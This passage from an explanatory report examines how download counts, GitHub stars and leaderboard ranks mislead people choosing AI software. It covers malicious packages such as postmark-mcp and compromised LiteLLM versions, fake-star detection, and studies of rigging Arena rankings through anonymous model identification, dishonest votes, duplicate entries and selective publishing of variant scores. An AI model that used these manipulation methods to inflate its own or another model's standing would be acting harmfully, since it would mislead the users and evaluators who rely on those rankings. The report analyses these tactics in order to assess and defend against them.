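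Checking the publisher's reputation might have added to users' false confidence. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer who used a real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub, and The Hacker News counted 31 other packages under the same account. Checking Postmark's own documentation would have exposed the package, because it was not listed there.

When Koi asked for an explanation, the publisher gave none and deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed would have kept forwarding their email.

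### A genuinely popular package: LiteLLM

LiteLLM helps programmers connect their software to models from many companies. It is one of the most popular AI packages, with 15 to 20 million installations a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They had gained access through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated builds. The malware collected passwords, keys to cloud services and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers.

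LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the attackers bypassed its usual release process and uploaded the files straight to PyPI. The source code on GitHub was unaffected. LiteLLM also checked earlier releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found them clean.

A package's download count is attached to its name, so anyone who can publish a new version under that name benefits from the count immediately. A developer who chose LiteLLM the day before the attack because millions of others used it would have been right that they did, but those people had used earlier versions. O'Reilly described this kind of attack to 404 Media as "hijacking trust they've already placed in someone else".

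Reports differ on how far the malicious versions spread:

| Source | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are probably the best, because it runs the registry and published them after the others. Evidence from the company FutureSearch also supports the longer period. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the source of the 46-minute figure, gives 11:25 UTC as the time PyPI blocked the files. But according to the timeline of its own investigation, FutureSearch was still able to download the malicious version at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI received its first report at the same time.

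Automated builds may install the same package many times a day, so the 119,000 downloads do not represent 119,000 victims. FutureSearch found that version 1.82.8 ran its malware during installation, but 1.82.7 did so only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The number of infected machines would not measure the damage either, because a single build machine can hold the passwords to much of a company's infrastructure.

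LiteLLM's popularity made the attack much more harmful. PyPI estimates that people and programs normally install the package about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes. Nearly half of those installations would have fetched the latest version, which was malicious. Most of the others probably specified an older version.

Many of the people at risk had never chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch identified 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly and found that 88% allowed the malicious versions. FutureSearch's own computer was infected this way when a code editor installed another package that needed LiteLLM.

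Popularity probably also helped people find the LiteLLM malware sooner. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, while OSV did not list postmark-mcp until nine days after its malicious version appeared. But luck played a part, because a bug in the LiteLLM malware started thousands of processes on FutureSearch's computer and forced a restart, which led to the investigation.

LiteLLM then strengthened its release process, but attackers succeeded again seven months later. LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October its own automated release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The March attack did not affect people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, because its package versions were fixed in advance. In October the malicious version also reached the sites from which LiteLLM distributes its images. LiteLLM's announcements don't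 include download figures for this version.

Attackers have compromised other popular AI packages. LiteLLM also reports that on 11 May 2026 researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of these was mistralai, which programmers use to connect to Mistral's models.

### Why a better counter would not be enough

Registries could prevent some of these failures by counting only downloads by distinct, genuine users. If Hugging Face and ClawHub had done this, users would have seen that the imitation of OpenAI's model and the two demonstration skills were new and little used. The low counts would not have proved them malicious, since most new artifacts are harmless, but they would have removed a false reason to trust them.

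LiteLLM's download count was real, so a more accurate counter would not have helped. Its malicious files were published under the correct name, so checking the publisher would not have helped either. That check would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter and postmark-mcp, however many people had downloaded them.

| Case | Would an accurate count have removed a reason for trust? | Would checking the official publisher have exposed it? |
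|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Yes | Yes |
| O'Reilly's and Silverfort's skills | Yes | No, they claimed no company's name |
| postmark-mcp | Perhaps, since its count was already low | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March and October 2026 | No | No |

The risk to LiteLLM users depended on which version they installed and when. PyPI recommends that developers specify exact versions and wait a few days before installing new ones. This gives others time to find malware, but it can also delay urgent security fixes.

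### How common are such cases?

These cases prove that a high count does not rule out malware, but they can't show how often popular artifacts are malicious. PyPI, which gets about 700 to 800 new projects every day, reports that most of the malware it sees is in new packages and that popular packages that turn malicious are a different kind of problem. This suggests that incidents like LiteLLM's are rare compared with ordinary malicious uploads, though each can affect far more people.

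Estimates of the share of ClawHub skills that are malicious vary widely. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, judged 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) likely to be malicious. Koi called 341 of 2,857 skills malicious (11.9%), but attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign. Without that campaign, Koi's rate would have been 6 in 2,522, or 0.2%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an audit took place before or after one group's uploads, and on whether hundreds of similar skills count separately.

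Neither estimate compares popular skills with unpopular ones, the comparison that someone relying on popularity needs. Case reports can't provide it, because they leave out popular artifacts that turned out to be harmless. They may also overrepresent popular malware, because researchers have more reason to look at the top of a list, as Meller did, and a malicious skill with three downloads may never get a report. But case reports also miss well-hidden malware in popular tools. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills still available on ClawHub between February and May 2026, even though the registry had introduced scanning.

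Many of these reports also come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Silverfort ends its report by recommending its own plugin, and Koi credits its own software with detecting postmark-mcp. Their technical findings are fairly trustworthy, because others were able to check them. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter, ClawHub repaired its counter, and both Postmark and OSV confirmed that postmark-mcp stole email.

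Their estimates of reach deserve more doubt, especially when they count each download as a victim. Affected companies have the opposite incentive, to make an attack look small. LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes was about a quarter of PyPI's, but LiteLLM was still investigating when it published that figure, and FutureSearch had independently reached a similar one.

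## Measurements: how many stars and downloads are faked

The case reports show that publishers fake popularity, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers need to know which account gave each star or who requested each download. GitHub publishes this information for stars, so the largest measurement covers GitHub stars. Registries publish much less about downloads, and the evidence on faked downloads is less complete.

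### How StarScout finds suspicious stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looks for fake stars in GHArchive, a public record of GitHub activity. The record includes 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024, with the account, project and time of each. The researchers wrote a program called StarScout that searches the record for two patterns.

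One pattern StarScout looks for is an account that has starred a single project and done at most one other thing on GitHub, in the same project on the same day. Such an account may be a throwaway, but it may also belong to someone who joined GitHub, starred one project and lost interest. StarScout therefore ignores these accounts unless a project has at least 50 stars from them. He and colleagues chose 50 because merchants often sell at least that many stars at a time.

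The other pattern, called lockstep, is a group of accounts that star the same projects at about the same time. A merchant who promises quick delivery to many customers has to reuse accounts, which leaves this trace. StarScout looks for a group of at least *n* accounts and *m* projects in which every project received stars from at least *ρn* of the accounts within a period Δ*t*. The settings were

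*n* = 50, *m* = 10, *ρ* = 0.5, Δ*t* = 30 days

so each project needs 25 stars from the group within 30 days. Suppose a merchant has 60 accounts and 12 customers, and uses 40 of the accounts for each order. The group fits the pattern even if a different 40 accounts serve each customer.

No known method can find the largest such groups exactly in data of this size, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook has used against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from one project and repeatedly adjusts the time window and the group to make the group larger, which is fast but can miss groups.

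Fake accounts also star well-known projects, probably to look normal. An earlier version of the study, *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), flagged 1,143 of the roughly 97,000 stars of Microsoft's code editor VS Code as suspected fakes. These were scattered over the years and barely affected its monthly totals. A clean-up step removes such cases by counting a project as having a fake-star campaign only if suspected fakes exceeded 50 and made up over half of its stars in the same month, and also make up over 10% of its stars overall.

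### Six million or 4.5 million

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Data end in | October 2024 | December 2024 |
| Suspected fake stars before clean-up | 4.53 million | 6.0 million |
| Suspected fake stars after clean-up | 3.1 million | 3.81 million |
| Projects with campaigns | 15,835 | 18,617 |
| Accounts in campaigns | about 278,000 | about 301,000 |
| Share of projects gaining 50 or more stars in July 2024 that had campaigns | 15.84% | 16.66% |

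The total rose because He and colleagues added data up to December 2024. The new data also changed the results for months they had already covered. For July 2024, the number of projects with campaigns rose from 3,216 to 3,499, probably because StarScout could recognise more groups using data on their accounts' later activity.

The well-known figure of six million suspected fake stars is the total before the clean-up. After the clean-up, 3.81 million remained, given by 301,000 accounts to 18,617 projects, an average of about 205 per project.

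Fake-star campaigns were rare until 2022 and surged in 2024. At the peak in July 2024, one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had a campaign. Fake stars were a much smaller share of all stars. The estimate by He and colleagues is no more than 1% in any month, but their totals imply slightly more, since 3.81 million fake stars are 1.2% of 326 million stars and most of the campaigns took place in 2024. A small number of fake stars can affect many of the projects counted because a project needs only 50 stars in a month to be included. The data don't cover 2025 or 2026.

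### How far to trust the detections

Hao He and colleagues tested StarScout on a malware campaign that the security company Check Point had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 projects (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). The researchers decided not to buy stars for the test because they would have been paying the people they were studying.

To check for false accusations, they counted how many of the flagged projects and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub:

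| | Random sample | Flagged, before clean-up | Flagged, after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects no longer on GitHub | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Accounts no longer on GitHub | 4% | 19% | 57% |

This is good evidence that most of the flagged projects were doing something illegitimate, though GitHub may have deleted some for piracy or malware rather than for fake stars. The evidence against individual accounts is weaker, since 43% of those in campaigns still existed and may belong to skilled fakers or to real people.

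Careful fakers can avoid both patterns by buying 40 stars instead of 50, spreading an order over many months, or using so many accounts that no group of 50 keeps reappearing. The clean-up also misses projects that are already popular. If a project gains 1,000 genuine stars in a month and buys 900 more, the fakes make up only 47% of that month's stars, so StarScout doesn't flag the project. StarScout is therefore much better at catching fake stars that make an obscure project look popular than those that inflate a popular project's count.

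If StarScout finds 81% of campaigns and has no false positives, the true share for July 2024 was roughly 16.66 / 0.81, or 20.5%. About one in 22 of the projects it didn't flag would then have had a campaign. It probably misses more than 19% of campaigns, because Check Point's campaign was conspicuous enough for investigators to notice.

StarScout can also wrongly flag real people. If a teacher has 60 students open GitHub accounts and star the course's project, and none of them ever returns, their stars look just like purchased ones and remain flagged after the clean-up. StarScout might also flag readers of the same newsletter who star the same ten projects within weeks of one another. About 15% of the accounts in campaigns also wrote code and created projects of their own. When He and colleagues inspected some of these accounts, a few seemed to be faking this activity too, but the researchers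 could not tell whether others were real.

Even if StarScout were right about 99% of projects, it would still wrongly list about 180. He and colleagues therefore say that its results alone do not justify punishing anyone. GitHub could check the results against private information such as internet addresses. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a study of abuse on GitHub, is among the studies that already use StarScout and therefore share its blind spots.

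### What the fake stars promoted

Most campaigns promoted projects that soon vanished, and about 84% of the projects were active for less than ten days. GHArchive does not keep a project's contents, so He and colleagues had to judge the deleted ones mostly by their names, which often suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. "Bot" appeared in 1,071 names and "crack" in 721. Surviving projects with similar names often contained malware, so the researchers infer that most of the deleted ones did too. One project they found before it was deleted had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes. It posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

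They could read the 1,783 projects that were still online. Of these, they classified every project that had reached GitHub's trending page or had links to published packages, plus a random sample of the rest. The table shows the five largest categories.

| Category | Reached the trending page | Linked to a package | Sample of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or phishing | 20.5% | 9.6% | 31.1% |
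| AI and language models | 32.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Blockchain | 12.8% | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| Tools and applications | 19.2% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Tutorials and demonstrations | 5.1% | 2.6% | 20.4% |

AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing, and the largest among those that reached the trending page. Many contained code for academic papers or startup products. Startups have a motive to buy stars because some investors treat stars as a sign that a product is viable.

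A project in the AI category may still be dangerous. One repository with 197 suspected fake stars looked like an ordinary machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. About a year later, it still had 175 of those stars.

*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of frameworks for building teams of AI agents, used a simpler test. It flagged a star if at least two of three things were true: the account was new, its profile was empty, or the star arrived in an hour when the project gained 50 or more stars. Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, was among the three projects with the highest share of flagged stars. Most of its flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. The study leaves open whether these accounts were bots or newcomers who joined GitHub just to star Langflow, perhaps after watching a popular video.

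Few of the promoted projects reached other people's software. He and colleagues could link only 229 of the 18,617 to packages on registries such as npm and PyPI, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. The security company Socket, which took part in the study, began warning its customers about packages with a history of fake stars. It found such packages in 283 of two million lists of the components in customers' software, about one in 7,000.

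### Whether bought stars attract real ones

To find out whether buying stars works, He and colleagues modeled how many real stars a project gained each month from the real and fake stars it had gained before. They put all the counts on a logarithmic scale and allowed for lasting differences between projects and for changes that affected every project in a given month. The estimates were

real stars this month ≈ 0.364 R₁ + 0.148 R₂ + 0.097 R₃ + 0.074 F₁ + 0.029 F₂ − 0.045 F₃

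R₁ and R₂ are the real stars gained one and two months earlier, and R₃ is the total up to three months earlier. F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the same counts for fake stars.

If a project doubles the fake stars it gains in one month, the model predicts about 5% more real stars the next month (2^0.074 ≈ 1.05). Doubling the real stars it gains predicts about 29% more. Fake stars still help slightly in the second month, but doubling the total of older fake stars predicts about 3% fewer real stars. He et al. conclude that bought stars help for less than two months and then become a liability.

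The fake stars may not have caused these changes. An inexperienced developer may both buy stars and neglect the project, which would also lead to fewer real stars later. The short-term benefit could partly be a measurement error, because the model counts as real every star that StarScout didn't flag. If a merchant delivers an order over two months and StarScout misses the second half, the model counts those purchased stars as real.

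Shen and Sood avoided the first problem by buying stars for randomly chosen Python packages. They found no sign that the bought stars attracted genuine ones. But they bought stars for only 25 packages, too few to detect a gain of 5%, so the two results don't conflict.

The long-term penalty is also unlikely to deter criminals. The model requires at least three earlier months of data for each project, so it mostly describes projects that lasted. Someone whose malware is online for only a week gets any short-term benefit and avoids the later penalty.

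### What fake engagement costs

In July 2024, He and colleagues found seven merchants selling GitHub stars through an ordinary Google search. Their minimum orders ranged from 20 to 100 stars, and most promised delivery within a week. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 report that compared cheap stars with "quality" ones. GitHub removed the cheap stars within a month, while the others came from accounts that bot detection was less likely to catch. *How to Ruin All of Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2025) gives more recent prices, including for accounts with a history of activity.

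| What is for sale | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One GitHub star, from seven merchants | $0.10 to $1.62 | He and colleagues |
| One cheap star | €0.08 | Swierzy and colleagues |
| One "quality" star | €0.80 | Swierzy and colleagues |
| 100 stars on the freelance site Fiverr | $8 | Nesbitt |
| An established GitHub account | up to $5,000 | Nesbitt |

The cheapest fake stars can be easy to spot. In May 2023, Shen and Sood bought stars from the merchant that charged $0.10 in the later price list, and all of them came from accounts created around 20 April. GitHub users also trade stars with one another without paying.

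The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter described earlier reached a trending position with 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. These price lists don't cover Hugging Face likes, so this estimate of what such a position might cost uses the prices of GitHub stars. 667 likes would cost $53 at Fiverr's rate of 8 cents each, and $1,081 at the most expensive merchant's rate of $1.62.

The downloads would add almost nothing to the cost. Spread over 18 hours, 244,000 downloads are about 3.8 requests per second. Each request only has to fetch one small file, so one ordinary computer could send them all if the site did not block or filter them. First place may therefore have cost between $50 and $1,100. The attacker may have paid less by creating accounts instead of buying likes, or more by buying more likes than necessary.

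Getting onto GitHub's trending page seems to be harder. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects with campaigns reached it, though He and colleagues had trending records for only five programming languages. They credit GitHub's ranking method with filtering out most of the fakes. Another likely reason is that most campaigns were small. The average campaign's 205 stars would have cost about $20 at the lowest merchant price.

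### Faked downloads and dependents

Downloads are easier to fake than stars, because nobody needs an account to download a package. Swierzy and colleagues found a free program for inflating npm counts and no sign that npm limits how often it counts downloads from the same address. According to *SpellBound* (2020), a study of packages with misleadingly similar names, about 94% of npm packages had fewer than 350 downloads a week in February 2020. A script could have put a new package ahead of all of those by downloading it about 50 times a day.

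Fake downloads are also harder to measure than fake stars. Each star comes from a named account, but PyPI's public logs record the package, time and program for each download, not an account. Researchers can use the logs to exclude programs that identify themselves as mirrors, but not a script that uses the same installer as everyone else. Shen and Sood's script, which made about 480,000 downloads, only had to stop the installer from reusing saved copies. These studies show how easily people can inflate the counts, but none estimates what share of downloads is fake.

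Swierzy and colleagues did measure another kind of faking, in which people publish worthless packages that depend on their other packages. This raises a package's number of dependents, which the criticality score mentioned earlier counts as a sign of importance. People did this to get money from a project called tea, which planned to pay developers according to how much other software relied on theirs.

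Swierzy and colleagues searched the npm packages registered with tea's trial system for recent ones with few versions and a further warning sign, such as removal by npm or dependencies that had nearly all appeared within four weeks of the package. They also counted as fake every package that depended on one of these, directly or indirectly, which brought the total to 71,710, or 2% of npm. They checked 100 of these at random and found no mistakes, so they can be 95% confident that at most 3% of the total were wrongly flagged.

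The effect on the rankings was far larger than 2%, since 532 of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents were fakes. None of the fakes reached the top 1,000 when the researchers also counted indirect dependents. Many of the supposedly important packages had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week, so comparing the two numbers could have exposed the problem. The spam continued, and Nesbitt estimates that such incentives produced 150,000 packages.

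### AI models and agent tools

There seems to be no estimate of how many downloads or likes across Hugging Face are fake. Outsiders see only a total for each model and can't check what produced it. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, one participant listed the removal of bot traffic and a software error among the possible causes of the decrease, but Hugging Face did not say in its reply which it was.

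A new model needs few downloads to stand out, as the example of the six programmers showed. Hugging Face (2026) reported in spring that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads in total. Its mid-year report gave the share as 85.6%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. A model would need far more downloads to join the most popular, since the top 200 account for almost half of all downloads.

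The two ClawHub demonstrations described earlier show that one person could add thousands of downloads to a skill, but not how many publishers did. Likes on Hugging Face should be easier to study than downloads, because outsiders can see which accounts gave them. HiddenLayer used this information to examine one repository's likes. If researchers also had the date of each like, they could search the whole site for groups of accounts that act together, as StarScout does on GitHub.

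## Leaderboard audits: what a high rank shows

A model's rank on a preference leaderboard reflects more thought than a star or a download, because voters have compared models' answers. The best-known preference leaderboard opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer or declares a tie before seeing the models' names.

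This anonymity prevents the herding described earlier, because voters can't favour a popular model if they don't know which model wrote each answer. Arena's votes are therefore much closer to independent tests than downloads are. But they measure which answer people prefer, not how safe a model is, and companies have some influence over which models and votes go into the ranking.

### From votes to ratings

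Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Arena's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, and a tie counts as half a win for each model.

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. The rating gap that fits this result is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. If B also wins 64 of 100 votes against C, then B is about 100 points above C, and A is about 200 points above C. The formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two.

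This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair, but it also lets votes on other models change a model's rank. If B and C had split their votes evenly, A's lead over C would have been 100 points instead of 200, even with the same votes on A.

Chance affects the ratings too. If a model has 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, its win rate has a standard error (typical chance error) of about 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points.

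### Private tests and published scores

A company that tests several versions of a model in private can benefit from this chance error. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could test unreleased versions on Arena under anonymous names and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 such versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

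Suppose 27 variants all have a true rating of 1200, and each measured score has a standard error of 11 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors above the true rating. The company would therefore publish a score of about 1222 for a model that is no better than the other 26. With 3,000 votes per variant instead of 1,000, the standard error would fall to 6.3 points, and the published score would be about 13 points too high on average.

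An extra 22 points makes little difference to users, since a model with that lead wins only 53% of votes. But it can move a model up several places where ratings are close together. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

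In its published reply, Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores was noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a company with two noisy scores can publish the higher one.

Arena's case was stronger on the size of the effect. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points from the simple calculation above. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, though they gave the figure as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these gains depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can say how much Meta gained.

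Any part of a gain that is due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and the model then receives 9,000 more, the expected excess falls to about 2 points. Any real difference between the variants remains. Arena argued that a lasting gain must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. But "better" here means that voters prefer the model's answers. A company that picks the winner of 27 variants is selecting for whatever pleases voters, which may or may not include safe behaviour.

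A high rank can also belong to a different model from the one people download, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The platform then added the version available on Hugging Face as a separate entry.

Companies can also train on the questions that Arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to the live site. Even so, the experiment suggests that a company can improve a model's Arena-style answers without improving much else.

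Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Eight of the audit's 13 authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Part of the dispute was about which models to label open. Arena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and gave its own figure of 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately from those with only downloadable weights, and their estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6% of the data.

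Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that a company tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive after its release. Arena also publishes a list of models it has retired. A company that wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model if the released version differs.

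Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test ends. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private tests to about three variants at a time.

### Rigged votes

To rig the vote, an attacker first has to recognise the anonymous models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how Google and university researchers identified models from the wording of their answers, with over 95% accuracy for most models. They then simulated an attacker who votes whenever the favoured model appears. The simulation ran on a copy of Arena's records, so it didn't affect the real ranking.

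Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 dishonest votes, while moving a model from 129th to 125th took 381. But the attacker has to wait for the favoured model to appear, so reaching first place took about 206,000 questions in all. The researchers estimated the cost at $440 if the site had no defences, mostly for building the program that recognises the model.

Arena already had some defences, including bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it worked with the researchers on adding logins and tests to tell humans from bots. Another proposed defence, ignoring votes on repeated questions, would force an attacker to prepare for each new question at about $2.20 apiece, raising the cost of the same rise in rank to roughly $450,000. Arena told the researchers it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

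*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also help a favoured model by voting on matchups between two other models, because the ratings are connected, as in the example of A, B and C. In a simulation with 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 votes rigged this way raised a mid-table model about 10 places, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the favoured model. Smaller improvements took hundreds of votes. The method still gained about five places when the favoured model never appeared.

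Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. Looking for unusual voting patterns caught cruder attackers, but an attacker who voted normally about 20% of the time reduced the detection rate to 20% and kept most of the gain. Discarding votes that contradicted the existing ratings still left gains of more than six places. This filter would also discard honest votes for a model that was better than its rating, so a strict version could keep an incorrect ranking in place.

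### Copies and carefully chosen questions

Some manipulations don't require dishonest votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that Bradley-Terry ratings are closely related to the Borda count, an election method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. Adding a weak candidate to a Borda election can change which of two stronger candidates wins.

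For example, suppose B beats A in 60% of votes. Against a weaker model C, A wins 80% and B wins 65%. If every pair gets the same number of votes, B has an average win rate of 62.5% and A has 60%, so B ranks first. If someone then enters an exact copy of C under another name, A's average rises to 66.7% and B's only to 63.3%. A now ranks first, even though voters' preferences haven't changed and most still prefer B to A.

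Fleisig and colleagues tested this and other methods on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models:

| Method | What the attacker does | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Casts up to 10,000 dishonest votes | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters ten copies of another model | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks up to 10,000 questions of a kind that suits the favoured model, then votes honestly | 15 places |
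| Nomination and prompting | Combines the last two | 45 places |

These are the largest gains, and most models moved much less. Even with nomination and prompting combined, only nine models rose more than 10 places. Strategic prompting is particularly hard to police because each vote is an honest opinion about the two answers. The researchers suggest grouping similar questions so that no single kind has too much influence.

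They also tested a version of the formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With this version, the largest gain from nomination fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Arena's main text leaderboard would be harder to manipulate because it has more than five million votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so 10,000 manipulated votes in their data would correspond to about 500,000 on the main leaderboard. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the researchers' dataset. The researchers did not test any of the methods on a live site.

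These attacks take more planning than faking stars or downloads, because a model has to outscore well-known rivals. There is no evidence that anyone has used them on Arena.

### How much first place means

Even without manipulation, first place can depend on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

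In both of the decisive votes, the second-placed version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect on a rating, and the two leaders were almost level. The method searches for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking, so it doesn't show that removing two votes at random would change the leader.

| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
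|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball figure shows that a ranking can be sensitive in this way even when nobody doubts the individual results. MT-bench's ranking was much less sensitive, perhaps because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, though it also compared only six models. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between rankings from human and AI judges.

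A buyer therefore has little reason to choose the first-placed model over the second based on rank alone. A gap of 100 points or more is much better evidence that voters prefer one model to the other. Such a gap could be evidence about safety only if voters notice unsafe behaviour and vote against it.

### What voters notice

Mathematical questions can test whether voters pick correct answers, because each answer is either right or wrong. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes and selected mathematical questions with a definite answer. They had two AI models mark the answers and kept the 2,143 pairs of answers on which both models agreed. When only one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still chose a winner 56% of the time, apparently because of differences in style.

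A correct answer helps a model win, so the ranking contains information about ability. But voters missed some errors they could have found with a calculator. They are even less likely to notice that a model has invented a source or would behave differently in another conversation.

The ranking also depends on what people ask. About 30% of the questions concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were just greetings, yet voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. Three Claude models ranked in the top five for data processing, although none was in the top 20 overall. Someone choosing a model for a crisis helpline would learn little from an average weighted toward programming and AI.

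Some votes may reward unsafe behaviour. When a person asks for help with something harmful, the safe response is usually to refuse, but that person will probably vote for the model that helps. If few people make such requests on Arena, these votes won't change the ranking much, and the ranking will contain little information about how models respond to harmful requests.

### Ranks and safety tests

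The best evidence would come from a large study comparing many models' leaderboard ranks with their scores on several safety tests. No such study seems to exist, but smaller comparisons suggest that the models people prefer are not always the safest.

*RSI Arena* (2026) compares ten models that AI agents had trained. People's ratings agreed fairly well with the models' progress on ordinary benchmarks (rank correlation 0.73). The models differed widely in safety, which was not part of the agents' instructions. Those trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse refused only 54% to 64% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 99% for a model that Nvidia had trained from the same starting point. With only ten models, a correlation between rating and safety would have to exceed 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate link.

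*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested whether models gave answers that were safe for the particular person asking. Models with higher safety scores tended to have lower helpfulness scores. If voters reward helpfulness, this would lower the safer models' rank on a preference leaderboard. This evidence is indirect, because the helpfulness scores came from the benchmark rather than from public votes.

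Larger and more capable models are not always the safest either. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gave its highest score, 86.2%, to Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and its lowest, 52.4%, to Cohere's Command R. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a later small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.89 out of 1. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher, both with 1.00, but their providers' filters had blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model. Those two scores therefore measure the filters and don't show how safe the models are without them.

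Choosing a highly ranked model could still lead a user to a safer one. In the 2025 comparison of 20 models, those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google were consistently among the safest, and several of these companies also do well on preference leaderboards. But the user would be relying on the developer's safety work, which they could look into directly. Even the six best models in that study gave unsafe answers at least half the time in tests of privacy and impersonation.

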